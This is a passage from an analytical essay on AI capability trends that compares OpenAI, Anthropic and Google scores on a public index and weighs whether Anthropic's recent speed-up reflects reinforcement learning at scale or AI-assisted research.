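Anthropic improved 1.5 times as fast in the last year as in the year before, while the industry's progress slowed slightly. Anthropic started the last year 4.5 points behind OpenAI, so the first 4.5 points of its 19.5-point gain closed that gap and only the other 15.0 raised the industry's record. These yearly gains depend on the dates chosen. If each year ends on 13 August, OpenAI's gains for the last two years become 21.0 and 11.7 points and Anthropic's become 14.4 and 18.0, but Anthropic still speeds up while the industry slows.

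The first year resembles the example of A and B. OpenAI led with GPT-4 but barely improved on it, while Anthropic and Google started lower but gained quickly. If all three had kept their 2023–24 pace, Anthropic would have led in July 2025 and Google a year later. The industry's yearly gain would have risen from 3.8 points in 2023–24 to 10.5 in 2024–25 and 11.6 in 2025–26, even though no company sped up.

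The actual gain in 2024–25 was 17.5 points, so on this calculation overtaking explains about half of the increase. That is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that Anthropic and Google could have kept up a follower's pace while leading. Their starting scores are also rough. Google's comes from PaLM 2-L, whose 90% interval runs from 106 to 127. Overtaking may still help explain why Epoch's search put the break in April 2024, before any reasoning model was released, since Claude 3 Opus had passed GPT-4 that February.

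After September 2024, the industry's trend mostly reflects OpenAI's models. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records for reasoning models up to June 2026, and a line through those 10 rises by about 14 points a year, compared with 14.2 for the industry. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5 set the other three records.

With all of OpenAI's models removed, the records start with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and rise by 13.9 points a year, so the pace doesn't seem to have depended on OpenAI. The other companies together improved at the same speed, roughly two months behind. Removing OpenAI changes the slope before the break much more, because OpenAI had a long lead during the slow first year. Without OpenAI, the yearly gain rises 1.6-fold between the first two periods instead of 4.6-fold.

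### The same speed-up at two companies

In November 2026, nostalgebraist used the difference between companies to question what METR had found. In nostalgebraist's account, the industry's trend became about twice as steep when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and has been roughly straight since. That change was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the industry for so long that its own trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's trend didn't change in 2024 but became about twice as steep in late 2025, and it looks roughly straight before and after that.

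Two companies each sped up once. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, since it isn't moving about four times as fast as it was before 2024. Few people credited AI assistance for the first speed-up, because coding agents weren't good enough in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why the second needs a different explanation. Both could come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later.

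The yearly gains support much of this. Anthropic's pace rose by only a quarter in 2024–25 and by half in the year after, while OpenAI's big change came in 2024–25. But OpenAI's pace much more than doubled in this table, because the table starts soon after GPT-4. OpenAI also wasn't the only company to speed up in 2024–25, since Google's yearly gain rose from 12.5 to 18.7 points. Google's rise is uncertain because PaLM 2-L's score has a wide interval, and if the true score were 108.5, Google's pace wouldn't have changed.

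Timing is a harder problem for the argument. Epoch classes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a reasoning model, and Anthropic released it in February 2025, seven months before the bend. It scored 7.5 points more than Anthropic's previous best, but over the next seven months Anthropic added only 5.1 points. So Anthropic's first reasoning model produced a jump but no lasting increase in pace. nostalgebraist can be right only if Anthropic was late to scale up reinforcement learning, rather than late to start it. That is possible, and nostalgebraist does specify large-scale training, but public scores can't confirm it.

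### Twelve days in June

The size of the bend in Anthropic's trend on the public index depends heavily on the end date. Between Claude 3 Opus, on 29 February 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 29 September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 to 146.9, or 12.9 points a year. For three end dates, the table shows the ratio of the pace after Claude Sonnet 4.5 to this earlier pace. The last column shows the same ratio for the industry's best score over the same dates, which rose 14.8 points a year in the earlier period.

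| End of the series | Anthropic, points a year | Anthropic, ratio | Industry, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 16.4 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 22.4 | 1.74 | 1.21 |
| 13 August 2026 (Fable 5's score carried forward) | 17.9 | 1.38 | 0.97 |

In late May, an analyst would have reported a modest speed-up. Twelve days later, the same calculation gave a ratio close to METR's, because Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8. By mid-August, about half of the apparent acceleration had disappeared because Anthropic had gone 65 days without a new record.

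All three end dates bias the comparison with the earlier period, which starts and ends on release days. Stopping on the day of a large record leaves out the wait that follows it. Carrying the score forward to August includes part of the wait for the next release but not the release itself.

Other choices mostly give ratios of around 1.4:

| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| End with Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 1.39 |
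| End with Anthropic's model of 1 September 2026, at 164 points | 1.43 |
| Fit least-squares lines to the records up to Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.23 |
| Fit least-squares lines to the records up to Claude Fable 5 | 1.43 |

The September score comes from a slightly later edition of the index. A fitted line reduces the effect of the last model because it also uses the scores in between, but including Fable 5 still raises the ratio by 0.2.

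Measurement error alone could explain most of these differences. If each score has an independent error of 1.8 points, the slope between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 has a standard error of 3.7 points a year, or nearly 0.3 in the ratio. The public index therefore supports a speed-up at Anthropic but can't distinguish a ratio of 1.3 from one of 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 uses more benchmarks and includes unreleased models from as late as the autumn, so it is better evidence about the recent pace than any row here.

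### Why 1.9 becomes 1.4

Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between its estimates. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

If the earlier figures understate how fast Anthropic was already improving, 1.9 is too high and the true figure is closer to the industry's 1.4. If instead other companies tuned their models more for benchmarks, some of their earlier gains may have been on benchmarks only. The industry's earlier slope would then be too steep and hide part of a real acceleration, so 1.4 would be too low.

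The public scores suggest that Anthropic was catching up with the industry, a third explanation that requires no flaw in the data. At all three end dates, the industry's ratio is lower than Anthropic's. The industry's earlier pace was faster, because OpenAI's acceleration falls mostly inside the baseline period. Anthropic also began the later period 3.1 points behind GPT-5, so when it gained 15.6 points by June, the industry's record rose by only 12.5. In the August row, the industry's ratio is 30% lower than Anthropic's, and METR's 1.4 is 26% lower than its 1.9. Catching up could therefore account for the whole gap, although METR's index and models differ from Epoch's.

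Unreleased models complicate the comparison further. If an industry series includes Anthropic's unreleased models but only the released models of other companies, Anthropic has a head start of several months at the end of the series. The industry's late slope then partly reflects Anthropic's own trend, and the ratio is higher than it would be if the series included every company's unreleased models.

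### Reinforcement learning or AI assistance

Cotra (2026) takes the opposing view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She accepts that Anthropic's progress may have sped up for a mix of reasons, but thinks automation by the company's own AI systems is probably most of why it is still fast. She took no part in METR's assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. METR's reasons for this judgement are redacted.

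Cotra also works out how much help AI would have to give. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. In symbols, if algorithms supplied a share s of the old growth, they must speed up by a factor of

1 + 1/s

which is 3 for a share of one half and 2.5 for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the first increases, it must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

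Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with a doubling. But Anthropic's April estimate implied that a doubling would take a gain of around 40 times. Whether 12 is enough depends on how severely a shortage of computing power limits research, which outsiders can't measure.

A sustained faster pace isn't by itself evidence that AI assistance is the cause. OpenAI's trend also stayed steep after 2024, and for much of that time its researchers had far weaker coding agents. dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report favours a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted, and that two of the 11 researchers quoted mention hiring.

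OpenAI offers a better test of whether AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace. If it did, OpenAI should have sped up too, because its models are nearly as good. If Anthropic instead sped up by adopting a method that OpenAI already used, that method would have had no new effect on OpenAI. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, makes the first of these arguments, using figures that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900% since July, and naively, the code they changed would imply an eightfold gain in productivity. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, unless OpenAI is following an entirely different strategy.

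The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of progress, because computing power limits it and better-chosen experiments could each produce more progress. OpenAI's capability scores are a more direct measure. They rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by about 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to the model of 3 September 2026, which scored 166. On those figures, OpenAI had no second speed-up by early September. Starting from o1 instead lowers the first rate to 11.5, which would allow for a second rate 1.3 times the first. Neither result looks like a doubling, which favours nostalgebraist's view, though Anthropic may have had better AI tools or used them more.

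A second speed-up may be visible elsewhere in OpenAI's data. METR rearranged OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training, and the plot bends at around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes largely explain the bend. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from about that time, known as Spud, in similar terms. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation.

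The acceleration would still matter if nostalgebraist's reading were correct. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two steps between better AI and faster progress: how much research work AI adds, and how much progress a given amount of research yields. Someone who doubts that AI work caused the recent speed-up should conclude that research became more productive, for example through reinforcement learning. Davidson himself thinks AI's contribution to research work has grown much more than he had expected.

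The two explanations also predict different things for companies that haven't yet had a clear break. If a training method is spreading, each company should speed up once, when it adopts the method at scale. If AI assistance is the cause, companies with equally good assistants should speed up at about the same time, including those that already sped up in 2024. Epoch's named-releases rule can't show which pattern holds because it pools several companies, and an analyst would need a separate trend line for each.

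### Which trend to use

Questions about causes call for a company's own trend. If Anthropic changes its training method, hires more researchers or hands work to its models, the effect should appear first in Anthropic's trend, whether or not the company leads the industry. Anthropic's safety threshold also concerns its own progress, so the industry figure of 1.4 can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

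The industry's trend is the better basis for forecasting the best model that anyone will have. Anthropic's pace between September 2025 and August 2026, 17.9 points a year, would put the record almost 4 points higher after a year than the industry's pace of 14.2 would. The record will gain those extra points only if Anthropic keeps up its recent pace as a leader. If it does, the industry's trend will steepen towards Anthropic's without any further acceleration, just as the joint frontier did when B passed A.

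An analyst should also choose the company before looking at the results, because the estimate for whichever company has recently surged is likely to be too high (the winner's curse). If three companies have the same true speed-up and each estimate has an error of 0.3, the highest estimate will on average be about 0.25 too high.
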